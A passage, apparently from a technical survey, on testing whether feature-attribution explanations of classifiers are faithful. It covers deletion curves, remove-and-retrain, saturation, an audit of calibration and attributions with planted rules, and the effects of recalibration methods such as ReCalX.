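The deletion curve carries the same idea through the whole input. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed it for images. The tester removes pixels from the most to the least important and plots the score against the fraction t removed. The result is the area under the curve,

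deletion area = ∫₀¹ p(x without its top fraction t) dt,

and a small area is good, because the score collapses early. An insertion curve runs the other way, adding the most important pixels first to an empty image, and there a large area is good.

These tests can contradict human judgement of the same highlights. In one ERASER task, which uses reports of clinical trials, the classifier's attention weights (the internal numbers with which it weighs words) matched human-marked evidence far better than its gradients did (0.506 against 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1). But removing the words with the most attention raised the score by 0.002 on average, while removing those with the largest gradients lowered it by 0.046. That classifier was poor at its task, and both changes are small. On the film reviews, where the classifier was much more accurate, attention again matched human highlights best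 but had lower comprehensiveness than LIME or gradients.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A drop in the score doesn't show that the removed words mattered unless the classifier can handle the text that remains. Petsiuk and colleagues describe how a test can accidentally create evidence. If the tester pastes an oval region of a photograph onto a plain canvas, the classifier may classify it as a balloon. They used plain grey for deletion and a blurred image for insertion, because blurring a small patch hardly affected a good classifier. Both choices are reasonable, but they affect how faithful the explanation appears.

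*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a classifier's behaviour on inputs with features removed as extrapolation. A tester can fill the gaps with realistic content from a generative model, but must then verify that model as well. *ICE* (2026) compared deleting words from text with replacing them and found that the faithfulness results differed by up to 44 percentage points. In 18 of 56 English set-ups that used deletion, the attributions did worse than a random baseline. Replacement has its own bias, since the new words may carry some of the information the tester meant to remove.

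*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions. The attribution must predict their effects within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must be valid. For masking, this means that the model saw masked text during training. Few released classifiers would allow a valid masking test under this rule.

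In a gentler variant discussed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), the tester masks words at random, keeping each with a probability equal to its attribution. A word with an attribution of 0.9 stays in about 90% of the copies. If a method gives higher attributions overall, more of the text remains and the sufficiency test is easier to pass.

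### Remove-and-retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs lower a network's accuracy. Their image network was right on 76.68% of ordinary test images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still held most of the information needed to classify them, so the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

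In the remove-and-retrain test, or ROAR, the tester computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. The tester repeats this with larger fractions of the pixels replaced. Accuracy should fall faster when the attributions are better.

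Hooker and colleagues checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features on top. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features were gone. On real photographs, three common attribution methods, including plain gradients, did no better than a random ranking.

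Retraining changes what the test measures, because the new network can learn from features that the original ignored. If a platform deleted "idiot" from all its training posts, a new classifier would rely more on "pathetic". Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. ROAR also scores attributions by accuracy on the true labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude from faithfulness tests.

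Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an attribution can improve its ROAR result while losing all information about the model. Suppose an input has two independent random bits, and the label equals the first. Some models rely on the first bit and others on the second, and a faithful attribution highlights the bit each model uses. Removing that bit destroys the label information only for models that rely on the first. If an attribution always highlights the first bit, removing that bit destroys the label information every time, so the attribution gets a better result even though it is the same for any model.

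The same thing happens with real images. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the classifier, yet when Song and colleagues blurred the maps, the ROAR result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. The cause is probably the shape of the erased area. On a set of bird photographs, a retrained network had 61.95% accuracy after 90% of the pixels were erased at random, but only 5.33% after one random rectangle of the same size was erased.

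### Saturation and redundant cues

Removal tests can be misleading when a classifier's scores are close to 0 or 1, even if the classifier handles missing words well. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives an example with two redundant cues. Removing one lowers the log-odds from +4.5 to +2.8, which divides the odds by more than five. The probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943, so a highlight of that cue has a comprehensiveness of 0.046, which makes the cue look almost irrelevant.

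Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes the two scores in Delaunay's example to 0.905 and 0.802 and raises the comprehensiveness to 0.102, although the highlight and the classifier's weighting of the cues stay the same. Comprehensiveness measured in probabilities therefore depends partly on how extreme a classifier's scores are, so a classifier with a higher value does not necessarily have more faithful explanations.

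Measuring the drop in log-odds removes this compression but not the effect of redundancy. In the flagged post, the drop from removing one insult still greatly understates that insult's importance, because the other remains.

### Calibration and confidence in typed decision models

Delaunay's example comes from a November 2026 audit of typed decision models, which are language models that return probabilities over declared answers in one pass and write no text. Unusually, the audit measures both calibration and explanations on the same systems. It covers seven models with published weights, from 0.42 to 27 billion parameters, and compares them with two ordinary language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma4-8B.

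Delaunay used five benchmarks of 300 items each. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and people have highlighted the words that matter. HANS uses the same task, but with sentence pairs whose shared words suggest the wrong answer. The third consists of synthetic emergency notes at three levels of urgency, some with alarming details that have no medical meaning. Tensor Trust mixes harmless queries with attempts to hijack a system's instructions, and the fifth benchmark contains planted rules.

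The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on the first three benchmarks, with models ordered by size. The two rightmost columns describe Shapley explanations computed on a smaller set of inputs.

| Model | ECE, e-SNLI | ECE, HANS | ECE, triage | Comprehensiveness, probability | Comprehensiveness, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-421M | 0.052 | 0.178 | 0.150 | 0.507 | 3.82 |
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.037 | 0.189 | 0.166 | 0.541 | 3.98 |
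| d1-3B | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.134 | 0.521 | 3.35 |
| Tev1-4B | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.108 | 0.587 | 5.21 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.024 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.602 | 6.22 |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.098 | 0.483 | 2.94 |
| Clef-27B | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.073 | not measured | not measured |

Calibration depended on the task as much as on the model. The two smallest models were fairly well calibrated on e-SNLI but badly overconfident on HANS, where they misclassified one kind of misleading pair about 80% of the time. On the triage notes, the larger models were underconfident. Clef-27B classified all 300 notes correctly, but its average score was about 0.93, so its ECE was 0.073. On Tensor Trust, Tev1-0.8B missed 89% of the attacks and had an ECE of 0.274, while Clef-27B caught 96% and had an ECE of 0.015.

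Recalibration usually worked. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Tev1-0.8B on HANS from 0.189 to 0.037 and the ECE of Tev1-4B on triage from 0.108 to 0.015. But temperature scaling worsened calibration for Qwen3.5-4B on e-SNLI when the model wrote its probabilities as text, because the written numbers took only a few values.

The models with the lowest ECE on e-SNLI also tended to have the highest comprehensiveness. This is weak evidence of a link, since there are only six models and most of the differences in ECE are within sampling error. Comprehensiveness also rises when a model's logits cover a wider range, and the log-odds column varies by a factor of two.

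The wording of the question also affected accuracy and calibration. When asked whether a patient required "immediate care", Tev1-4B answered yes for every urgent patient as well as every life-threatening case, although only the latter counted as correct. Its accuracy was 66.7% and its ECE 0.269. Delaunay then specified that the question concerned resuscitation and excluded urgent cases. The false alarms on urgent patients disappeared, accuracy rose to 88.7% and the ECE fell to 0.070. But if no false alarms remained, the other 34 errors must all be missed life-threatening cases, about a third of the 100 in the set. The better-calibrated version would therefore be more dangerous in a hospital that acted on its answers without adjusting the threshold.

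Laya-421M is another reason not to read too much into a low ECE. On the original question, its ECE was only 0.025, but it missed two thirds of the emergencies.

Besides the probabilities, these models return a number labelled "confidence". Delaunay found that Ollama, the program that ran the models, computes it from the top probability alone:

confidence = (p_max − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

where K is the number of possible answers. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the confidence is 0.844. A slightly older version of Ollama used a formula based on entropy and would have given 0.632 for the same probabilities. Neither number estimates how often the model is right. An application that acts only above a confidence of 0.8 could change its behaviour after a software update, with no change to the model.

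The rescaling is harmless for ranking decisions as long as the set of answers stays the same, but it fails when an application merges answers. On HANS, the model chooses among entailment, neutral and contradiction, and the benchmark counts the last two as one answer, "non-entailment". Suppose the model returns 0.40 for entailment and 0.30 for each of the others. Non-entailment wins with 0.60, but Ollama has already computed the confidence from entailment's 0.40, as (0.40 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.10. The user sees non-entailment with a probability of 0.60 and a confidence of 0.10. For all seven models, this confidence was worse than the merged probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

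Some models answer differently when users send several questions about the same text in one request. Combining questions changed 15.2% of Nimble-9B's multiple-choice answers and 13.7% of Clef-27B's yes/no answers. Delaunay computed all attributions from questions sent one at a time, so they may not explain the scores that the same models return for combined requests.

### Attributions in the audit

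Delaunay tested explanations for six of the decision models and Qwen3.5-4B on 100 inputs, 60 from e-SNLI and 40 triage notes. Each model answered about 120,000 queries. The explanation methods were leave-one-out, LIME and two versions of KernelSHAP, one explaining the probability and the other the log-odds. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of word subsets.

Both Shapley versions clearly beat leave-one-out and hardly differed from each other. Across the six decision models, the probability version scored 0.001 to 0.014 higher on comprehensiveness in probabilities, and the log-odds version scored about 1% higher on comprehensiveness in log-odds. Neither difference was statistically significant. Because each version did slightly better on its own scale, a test on one scale cannot show which is more faithful.

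Leave-one-out fails on one emergency note about a 31-year-old man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, both signs of a stroke. According to the note, he also wears glasses for reading and arrived by ambulance at a relative's insistence. Tev1-4B gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care, and removing any single word lowered it by less than 0.01. The five largest drops came from removing "minutes", "droop", "glasses", "arrived" and "insistence". A doctor would see these five words highlighted, but only "droop" is a sign of a stroke.

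"Glasses" can outrank "slurred" because the stroke signs are redundant, so removing one barely changes the model's output. Delaunay attributes the ranking to saturation, but saturation explains only why the drops are so small. Measuring the drops in log-odds would leave the words in the same order, because for a yes/no question, converting probabilities to log-odds never reorders leave-one-out drops. LIME and KernelSHAP also remove words in groups, which exposes the signs' combined effect. LIME and the log-odds version of KernelSHAP ranked "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" first. The probability version of KernelSHAP ranked "slurred" first and "ambulance" second.

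All three of these methods ranked "ambulance" in the top five. We cannot tell from the note alone whether the explanations or the model are wrong. The ambulance came because a relative insisted, not because of the patient's condition, but the model may still treat the word as a sign of urgency. If it does, the explanations are faithful and the error is in the model.

The choice of removal method again affected the results. For the three-way e-SNLI question on Tev1-0.8B, comprehensiveness was 0.664 for the log-odds Shapley ranking and 0.195 for a random ranking when Delaunay deleted words. When Delaunay replaced each word with a mask symbol instead, the figures were 0.598 and 0.297. The symbol lowered the score wherever it appeared, which narrowed the gap between the two rankings.

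Delaunay also compared the attributions with words that the ordinary language models named as their reasons. Delaunay scored both by the share of top words that lay in sentences describing real clinical signs, counting only notes that the model had classified correctly. Random words would score about 33%. The words Qwen3.5-4B named scored 45% and those Gemma4-8B named scored 53%, while Shapley attributions for the four larger decision models scored between 51% and 58%. The fairest comparison is within Qwen3.5-4B, where attributions scored 57% and named words scored 45%, although the two came from different modes of the model.

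Agreement with the clinical signs mainly measures plausibility, because the signs determine the correct answer but the model may not have used them. On Tev1-0.8B, leave-one-out agreed best with the signs, at 55% compared with 48% for the Shapley methods, although it did worse on the removal tests.

### Planted rules

When a removal test on ordinary text gives a result near zero, the explanation may be unfaithful or the test may be unable to detect a faithful one. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes this problem and proposes using pairs of sentences with a known difference. Each original contains exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words, and its partner lacks that word. Originals with two such words are excluded because the remaining one would preserve the sentiment. Deleting a positive word should make the classifier's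 output less positive, and a test that cannot detect this is broken.

Delaunay planted a classification rule in the question as well as words in the notes. In one item, a note about a minor sunburn contains the word "saffron", and the question includes an instruction to classify any note with that word as an emergency. Without the rule, the models gave these notes less than a 2% probability of being an emergency. Other rules apply if either of two code words appears, only if both appear, or if any of three appears.

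A planted rule is informative only if the model follows it. Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed the rules in 84% to 96% of cases. Laya-421M almost never did, even though it was the most accurate model on e-SNLI. The larger models still made errors with lookalike words. When the code word was "velvet", they ignored "velvetwood" in only about 30% of cases.

Delaunay then explained up to six rule-following cases per rule and model. The table shows the share of the k top-ranked words that were code words, where k is the number of code words.

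| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | Shapley, probability | Shapley, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Either of two | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Any of three | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Both of two | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| One, with a lookalike | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

LIME did well except when the code words were redundant. Leave-one-out also failed in that case, and it did the worst of the four methods when the note contained a lookalike word. One could argue but not prove that "glasses" was a bad explanation for the stroke note. In this test, one can check an explanation against the rule, because the model followed an instruction in which only the code words count.

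Planted rules can also be used to check the removal tests. With two redundant code words, comprehensiveness ranked the methods correctly, with 0.51 for leave-one-out, 0.59 for LIME and 0.74 for both Shapley versions, but its absolute value was misleading. The probability version of KernelSHAP found the code words about equally well under the one-word rule and the any-of-three rule, yet its comprehensiveness was 0.83 under the one-word rule and 0.59 under the any-of-three rule. In a 15-word note, Delaunay's version of the measure removes the top 1, 2, 3 and 8 words. With three redundant code words, removing the top 1 or 2 leaves at least one code word in place, so the score stays high. Even a perfect ranking would then get only about half the comprehensiveness it gets under a one-word rule.

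A ranking of single words cannot distinguish an OR rule from an AND rule, because both give equal credit to the two code words. Their interaction can:

interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither),

where v is the model's output. Under an OR rule, with probabilities of 0.99 for both words, 0.98 for either alone and 0.02 for neither, the interaction is −0.95. Under an AND rule, with 0.98 for both and 0.02 otherwise, it is +0.96. In the audit this check had the right sign in at least 98% of cases, which also confirms that the models were applying the rules as written.

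The choice of scale did matter here. Delaunay computed the interactions of all pairs among the five top-ranked words in each note, without using information about which words were the code words. With log-odds, the method identified the right pair and the right rule in 97.5% of the two-word OR cases, against 87.7% with probabilities. For AND rules, it was right in every case with probabilities and in 91.1% with log-odds. Log-odds separate pairs that look alike near a probability of 1, but they also magnify tiny differences near 0. For Qwen3.5-4B, log-odds gave no advantage on OR rules even though its scores were just as saturated.

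Delaunay tested whether this extra information was useful by asking four other models to predict how Tev1-0.8B would classify 55 notes. The predictors saw the note and an explanation, but not the rule. For notes with only one of the two words required by an AND rule, Gemma4-31B predicted none of ten correctly from single-word attributions, but all ten when it also had the signs of the interactions. One other predictor improved almost as much, and the other two barely changed.

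These results hold for explicit instructions about conspicuous words in short, synthetic notes. Real decisions usually depend on many weak cues whose combined effect nobody knows in advance. The explained cases also exclude every case where the model broke the rule, although auditors most need explanations for errors. A method that fails on planted rules is faulty, but one that passes may still fail on ordinary text.

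### Legal experts and extracted reasons

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, combined removal tests with expert judgement. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Its F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, was 0.77. They then used two methods to extract passages as reasons for its predictions. MaRC searches for a set of passages that is sufficient, comprehensive and short. ISR tries several attribution methods on each document and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

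The study used normalised versions of the two measures. When no drop is negative, they reduce to

normalised sufficiency = (p(r alone) − p(blank)) / (p(x) − p(blank))

normalised comprehensiveness = (p(x) − p(x without r)) / (p(x) − p(blank)),

where "blank" is a document with all its text masked. High values are good for both. If the full text scores 0.9, the extracted passages alone 0.7, the text without them 0.6 and a blank document 0.5, sufficiency is 0.50 and comprehensiveness 0.75. Dividing by the full range makes classifiers with extreme scores and those with moderate ones easier to compare.

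MaRC scored best, with 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, and random passages scored 0.25 and 0.45. A legal expert then read only the passages from ten cases and judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to reach one. ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine cases and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on", or broke off just before the relevant fact. Whole paragraphs that another expert had selected from the same cases were sufficient far more often, even though they contained fewer words in total than MaRC's passages.

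The study illustrates how far faithfulness results and plausibility can diverge, but it does not prove that MaRC's explanations were faithful. MaRC searches for passages that do well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so its high values on those measures are partly due to its design. Given only MaRC's passages, the classifier had an F1 of 0.58, not much better than the 0.51 it had with random passages. Remove-and-retrain ranked the methods differently, with ISR ahead of MaRC and plain attention weights ahead of both. The verdicts also come from one expert and ten cases. The fragments may accurately reflect a classifier that responds to legally meaningless text, or they may be a by-product of the extraction methods.

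A much larger study of cancer reports covers the reverse case, in which reasons are plausible but a classifier may not use them. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected 99,125 passages that specialists had highlighted as evidence for where a cancer began. They assumed that all the passages were plausible, but not that any classifier relied on them. They then added the passages to a classifier's training data. Their stronger model's accuracy was 90.4% whether they added all the passages or first removed the least sufficient 3% or 16%. Adding the same number of ordinary labelled reports instead raised it to 90.8%.

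## Recalibrating a classifier before explaining it

Engineers can also use labelled data to correct a classifier's scores before computing explanations. Perturbation methods such as LIME and SHAP, which alter the input and record the score, will often give different attributions after the correction. It is harder to show that the new attributions are more faithful, partly because the usual tests of faithfulness use the same scores.

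### The 2022 experiment

Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, compared explanations of image classifiers before and after recalibration. They used five trained networks and three sets of photographs: CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes), Food-101 (dishes) and a collection of bird species. All five networks were initially miscalibrated. The worst calibrated was VGG16 on CIFAR-100, which was right on 68% of images and had an ECE of 0.200. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.044, and Dirichlet calibration, which fits a full matrix of weights to the logarithms of the scores, reduced it to 0.048.

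They then explained 2,500 images from each set with four methods. Two use gradients. Sensitivity takes the slope of the score with respect to each pixel, and Integrated Gradients averages such slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one. The other two need only the scores. RISE, the method for which Petsiuk and colleagues devised the deletion curve, masks the image at random thousands of times and averages the masks, weighting each by the score of the masked image. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest smooth mask that makes the score drop sharply.

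Recalibration clearly changed the maps from RISE and Meaningful Perturbation. They became less noisy, and deleting their highest-ranked pixels lowered the score faster. The maps from the gradient methods hardly changed. Recalibration also had little effect in early trials with three other methods that use a network's internals (Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT), and Scafarto and colleagues left those methods out.

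The small effect on Sensitivity is to be expected. For two classes, temperature scaling only rescales the gradient, and Scafarto and colleagues removed any difference in scale by making each map run from 0 to 1. With more classes, the gradient of the winning class's score p is

∇p = (p/T) × Σ pₖ(∇z − ∇zₖ),

where z is the winning logit and the sum runs over the rival classes k, with scores pₖ and logits zₖ. A new temperature changes how much weight each rival gets, so it can alter the map, but only through those weights.

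Meaningful Perturbation is much more exposed to the temperature. It looks for the mask that minimises

λ × (area masked) + β × (roughness of the mask) + score of the masked image,

where λ and β are fixed weights. Suppose a mask lowers a two-class logit from 8 to 6. At T = 1 the score falls by 0.002, and at T = 2 it falls by 0.029, nearly 14 times as much, while the penalty for the mask stays the same. Recalibration therefore changes which masks are worth their cost. Scafarto and colleagues note that the method produces visual artefacts unless someone tunes it carefully, and they did not tune its optimisation settings. Part of the improvement may come from a better balance between the three terms, which an engineer could also get by adjusting λ and β.

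Their best evidence against that reading comes from varying the temperature by hand for two networks on CIFAR-100. The deletion area for Meaningful Perturbation was smallest when the network was calibrated, which would have no obvious explanation if recalibration were only a lucky change of settings. They also added slight noise to 150 images, 40 times each, and found that Meaningful Perturbation's maps varied considerably less after recalibration. Most other methods were no more stable.

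### Deletion tests on a changed score

These deletion results compare curves drawn from different scores. If recalibration lowers the score of the intact image from 0.98 to 0.88, the area under the deletion curve will tend to shrink even if the map stays the same. Scafarto and colleagues therefore divided each curve by the score of the intact image, so that every curve starts at 1. To check for bias, they deleted image patches in random order. The normalised curves were similar before and after recalibration, so they concluded that the normalisation introduced none.

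Dividing by the initial score fixes where the curve starts, but not its shape. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the intact image a logit of 4 and a tester deletes the same pixels in the same order at two temperatures:

| Logit as deletion proceeds | Normalised score, T = 1 | Normalised score, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (intact image) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

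At the higher temperature, the curve falls faster at first and more slowly later. Recalibration can therefore make a map that removes the evidence gradually look better and one that removes it at once look worse, even though neither map has changed. The check with random deletion rules out a bias only for curves shaped like those from random deletion. A good map lowers the logit early, so the normalised test may understate the benefit of recalibration for Meaningful Perturbation.

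A fairer comparison would test the maps from the uncalibrated and calibrated networks on the same network at the same temperature. Scafarto and colleagues instead tested each map on the version of the network it came from. They also counted how often a map beat a random one on the same version, and this share rose after calibration in all but one combination of network and method. This result is harder to dismiss than the change in area because the map and the random one are scored on the same scale.

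The comparison is harder to interpret for Dirichlet calibration, which can change the predicted class. When it does, the maps before and after explain different decisions. Scafarto and colleagues suggest that these class changes are why Dirichlet calibration affected the results more than temperature scaling did. They also caution that deletion tests seem to favour methods that highlight whole regions over those that pick out fine detail, which would put the gradient methods at a disadvantage with or without recalibration.

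### Information and calibration error

Scafarto and colleagues recalibrated their networks on ordinary photographs, but a perturbation method almost always queries the classifier on altered ones. Decker and colleagues argue that calibration on altered inputs is what matters. Their theory concerns the predictive power of a set of features S. This is how much lower the classifier's average log loss is when it is given the features in S and replacements for the rest than when every feature is replaced.

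The argument starts from a general fact about log loss. For any classifier,

average log loss = H(Y) − information + calibration error.

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class before the input is known. The information is the mutual information between the classifier's output and the true class, which is how much the output reduces that uncertainty. The calibration error is the extra loss from outputs that don't match the class frequencies among the inputs that receive them. Decker and colleagues measure this error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two distributions. The KL divergence has no upper limit, so its values are not comparable with an ECE.

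When fixed replacements hide every feature, the classifier returns the same output for every input. That output carries no information, and its log loss is H(Y) plus the divergence between the true class frequencies and the output. Decker and colleagues call this divergence the baseline bias. H(Y) cancels when we subtract the loss with S visible, which leaves

predictive power of S = baseline bias + information − calibration error.

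Suppose half of all posts are harassment and the classifier gives 0.5 to a fully masked post, so the baseline bias is zero. With only the insults visible, it gives half of the posts 0.99 and the other half 0.01, and it picks the right class 80% of the time. The information is 0.19 and the calibration error is 0.43, so the insults have a predictive power of −0.24. They appear worse than useless, even though they let the classifier label most posts correctly. If an engineer recalibrates the two scores to 0.80 and 0.20, the calibration error falls to zero and the predictive power rises to 0.19.

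The baseline bias can't reorder features in a Shapley explanation of predictive power. It adds the same amount for every non-empty set S, so each feature gets an equal share of it. Calibration error can distort the ranking only when it differs between sets. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated for every set, predictive power equals information and the Shapley values divide only the information among the features.

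The formula is exact for fixed replacements such as an average value or a blank pixel. A blurred photograph still contains some information about its class, which lowers the predictive power of S by the amount of that information.

A more important limit is that predictive power depends on the true labels. The decomposition measures which features help a classifier predict correctly across a whole population. A moderator may instead want to know why a particular post scored 0.95, and a feature can strongly influence that score without making the classifier more accurate.

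### The bound for single explanations

Decker and colleagues also give a theorem about explanations of single decisions. Let φ be the attributions of d features for an input x, let φ* be the attributions that a classifier calibrated on every subset of features would yield, and let CE_max be the largest calibration error over all subsets. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/d) × ‖φ(x) − φ*(x)‖² ≤ 2 × CE_max + √(8 ln(1/δ)).

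The left side is the mean squared difference between the actual and the ideal attributions. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term on the right is √(8 × 3.00), or about 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so two of them can differ by at most 2, and their mean squared difference is at most 4. At this confidence level, the bound therefore holds for any two explanations, even unrelated ones.

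Better calibration doesn't reduce the second term, which depends only on δ. When the calibration error is zero, the actual and ideal explanations are identical, but the bound on their difference is still 4.9. The second term falls below 4 only when δ is above 0.135, which means less than 87% confidence.

The first term is more useful by itself. Replacing each score with the true class frequency among inputs with the same output gives attributions φ*. For Shapley values and leave-one-out attributions, the squared difference between the original attributions and φ*, averaged over all inputs, is at most 2 × CE_max. By Pinsker's inequality, the average squared error of a score is at most half its calibration error. Both kinds of attribution are built from differences between two scores, and the squared error of a difference is at most twice the sum of the two squared errors, which gives 2 × (½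 + ½) × CE_max.

If the largest calibration error is 0.262, the mean squared difference can be at most 0.52, which allows a typical gap of up to 0.72 per feature. Reducing the error to 0.008 lowers these limits to 0.016 and about 0.125. A large enough reduction in calibration error therefore guarantees that explanations will on average be close to the calibrated ideal.

Both versions give only an upper limit on the harm from miscalibration, so neither shows that there is any. With additive logits, for example, a badly overconfident classifier and its recalibrated version rank the features identically in log-odds. Also, the ideal φ* is an explanation of the recalibrated scores, so being close to it is an improvement only for someone who already prefers those scores.

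### ReCalX

The theory calls for calibration under every perturbation that an explanation method uses. Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, approximates this with a separate temperature for each level of perturbation. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, an earlier version of the work, set out the procedure:

1. Define the perturbation level of an input as the share of its features that are hidden, and divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins.
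2. Take some labelled inputs that the classifier was not trained on. The experiments used 200.
3. For each bin, make ten altered copies of every input by hiding random features, with a share hidden that falls in that bin. This gives 2,000 altered inputs per bin.
4. Fit one temperature per bin by minimising the log loss on those inputs against the true labels.
5. Run LIME, SHAP or a similar method as usual. Each time it queries the classifier, find the share of features hidden and divide the logits by the temperature for that bin.

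Temperatures fitted in this way vary with how much of the input is visible. A classifier that stays very confident with 90% of a photograph missing will get a high temperature for that bin, which will move its scores there towards an even split between the classes.

Decker and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on networks for tabular data. The table gives the largest calibration error at any perturbation level for some of these models. ViT is a vision transformer, SigLIP matches images with text, and the multilayer perceptron is a simple neural network.

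| Model and data | Features replaced by | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, photographs | zeros | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121, photographs | zeros | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT, photographs | zeros | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP, photographs | zeros | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| ViT, photographs | blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| Multilayer perceptron, credit | averages | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |
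| Tabular ResNet, credit | averages | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on unaltered inputs, increased the largest error for the vision transformer and for seven of the eight combinations of network and data in the main tabular experiment. This is probably because these models were slightly underconfident on unaltered inputs. The fitted temperature would then be below 1 and make all scores more extreme, including those on altered inputs that were already too extreme. Following the advice in *Calibrate to Interpret* could therefore degrade the scores that the explanation depends on.

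ReCalX reduced the largest error in every case, though hardly at all for the tabular ResNet on credit data. Using blurring instead of zeros as the replacement lowered the uncalibrated vision transformer's error from 0.262 to 0.037 and required no labels, but it made almost no difference for ResNet50.

Calibration errors usually grew as more features were hidden, but ResNet50's were largest when fewer were hidden. No single correction for masked inputs would therefore suit every model. A few hundred labelled inputs were enough to get most of the benefit of recalibration, and using more than ten bins added little.

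The errors in the table are maxima over perturbation levels, but the theorem requires the maximum over individual subsets of features. The scores at one level can be right on average but too high when one half of a photograph is visible and too low when the other half is. The same problem occurs when a classifier is calibrated for all posts together but not for the posts in each language.

### Features that the classifier ignores

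Because its temperature depends on how many features are hidden, ReCalX can give credit to a feature that has no effect on the classifier. Suppose a post has two words, A and B. The logit is 4 when A is present and 0 when A is hidden, and B has no effect. The ordinary Shapley values of the probability are 0.48 for A and 0 for B. If ReCalX uses a temperature of 1 for the full post, 2 when one word is hidden and 4 when both are, the values become 0.43 for A and 0.05 for B.

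| Words visible | Logit | Temperature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 1 | 0.982 |
| A only | 4 | 2 | 0.881 |
| B only | 0 | 2 | 0.500 |
| neither | 0 | 4 | 0.500 |

Adding B to A raises the score from 0.881 to 0.982, only because the temperature drops. The Shapley value of B becomes 0.05 and that of A falls to 0.43. Fitting a separate temperature for each subset would remove the problem here. The classifier behaves identically with A alone and with both words, so those two subsets would get the same temperature. But d features have 2ᵈ subsets, which is too many temperatures to fit for a photograph.

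The effect will be small when neighbouring bins have similar temperatures, or when an input has so many features that hiding one more rarely changes its bin. It could matter for a tabular classifier with half a dozen features, where hiding each one moves the input to a different bin.

### Retraining and robustness

Decker and colleagues used remove-and-retrain to check whether ReCalX identifies the important features better. For each tabular data set, they ranked the features by Shapley explanations averaged over 1,000 cases. On electricity price data, removing the top three features and retraining raised the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original ranking. Wherever the two rankings differed, the ReCalX ranking led to the larger loss. Results were similar on six other data sets and with LIME.

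The result agrees with the decomposition, because both concern how much information the features carry about the labels. It is weaker evidence about what drove the original classifier's scores, because Song and colleagues proved that an attribution can do better on this test while losing all information about the model. ReCalX also fits its temperatures to true labels, so we should expect some success on a test that uses labels.

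A robustness test made tiny changes to 200 photographs and measured how much the explanations changed. ReCalX lowered both the average and the maximum change for all four image models, three explanation methods and two kinds of replacement.

| Model, method and replacement | Average change, before | Average change, after | Maximum change, before | Maximum change, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, LIME, zeros | 1.498 | 1.155 | 2.339 | 1.571 |
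| DenseNet121, KernelSHAP, zeros | 1.465 | 1.125 | 2.649 | 1.535 |
| DenseNet121, leave-one-out, zeros | 0.716 | 0.602 | 0.777 | 0.776 |
| ViT, KernelSHAP, blur | 1.631 | 1.571 | 2.998 | 2.796 |

The gains were generally smaller with blurring, which had also caused less miscalibration in most of the models. This supports the claim that miscalibration is one source of instability. Stable explanations are more useful to an auditor, who would otherwise get different reasons for two nearly identical photographs. But stable explanations are not necessarily faithful, since a method that returned the same map for every photograph would be perfectly stable without reflecting how the classifier made each decision.

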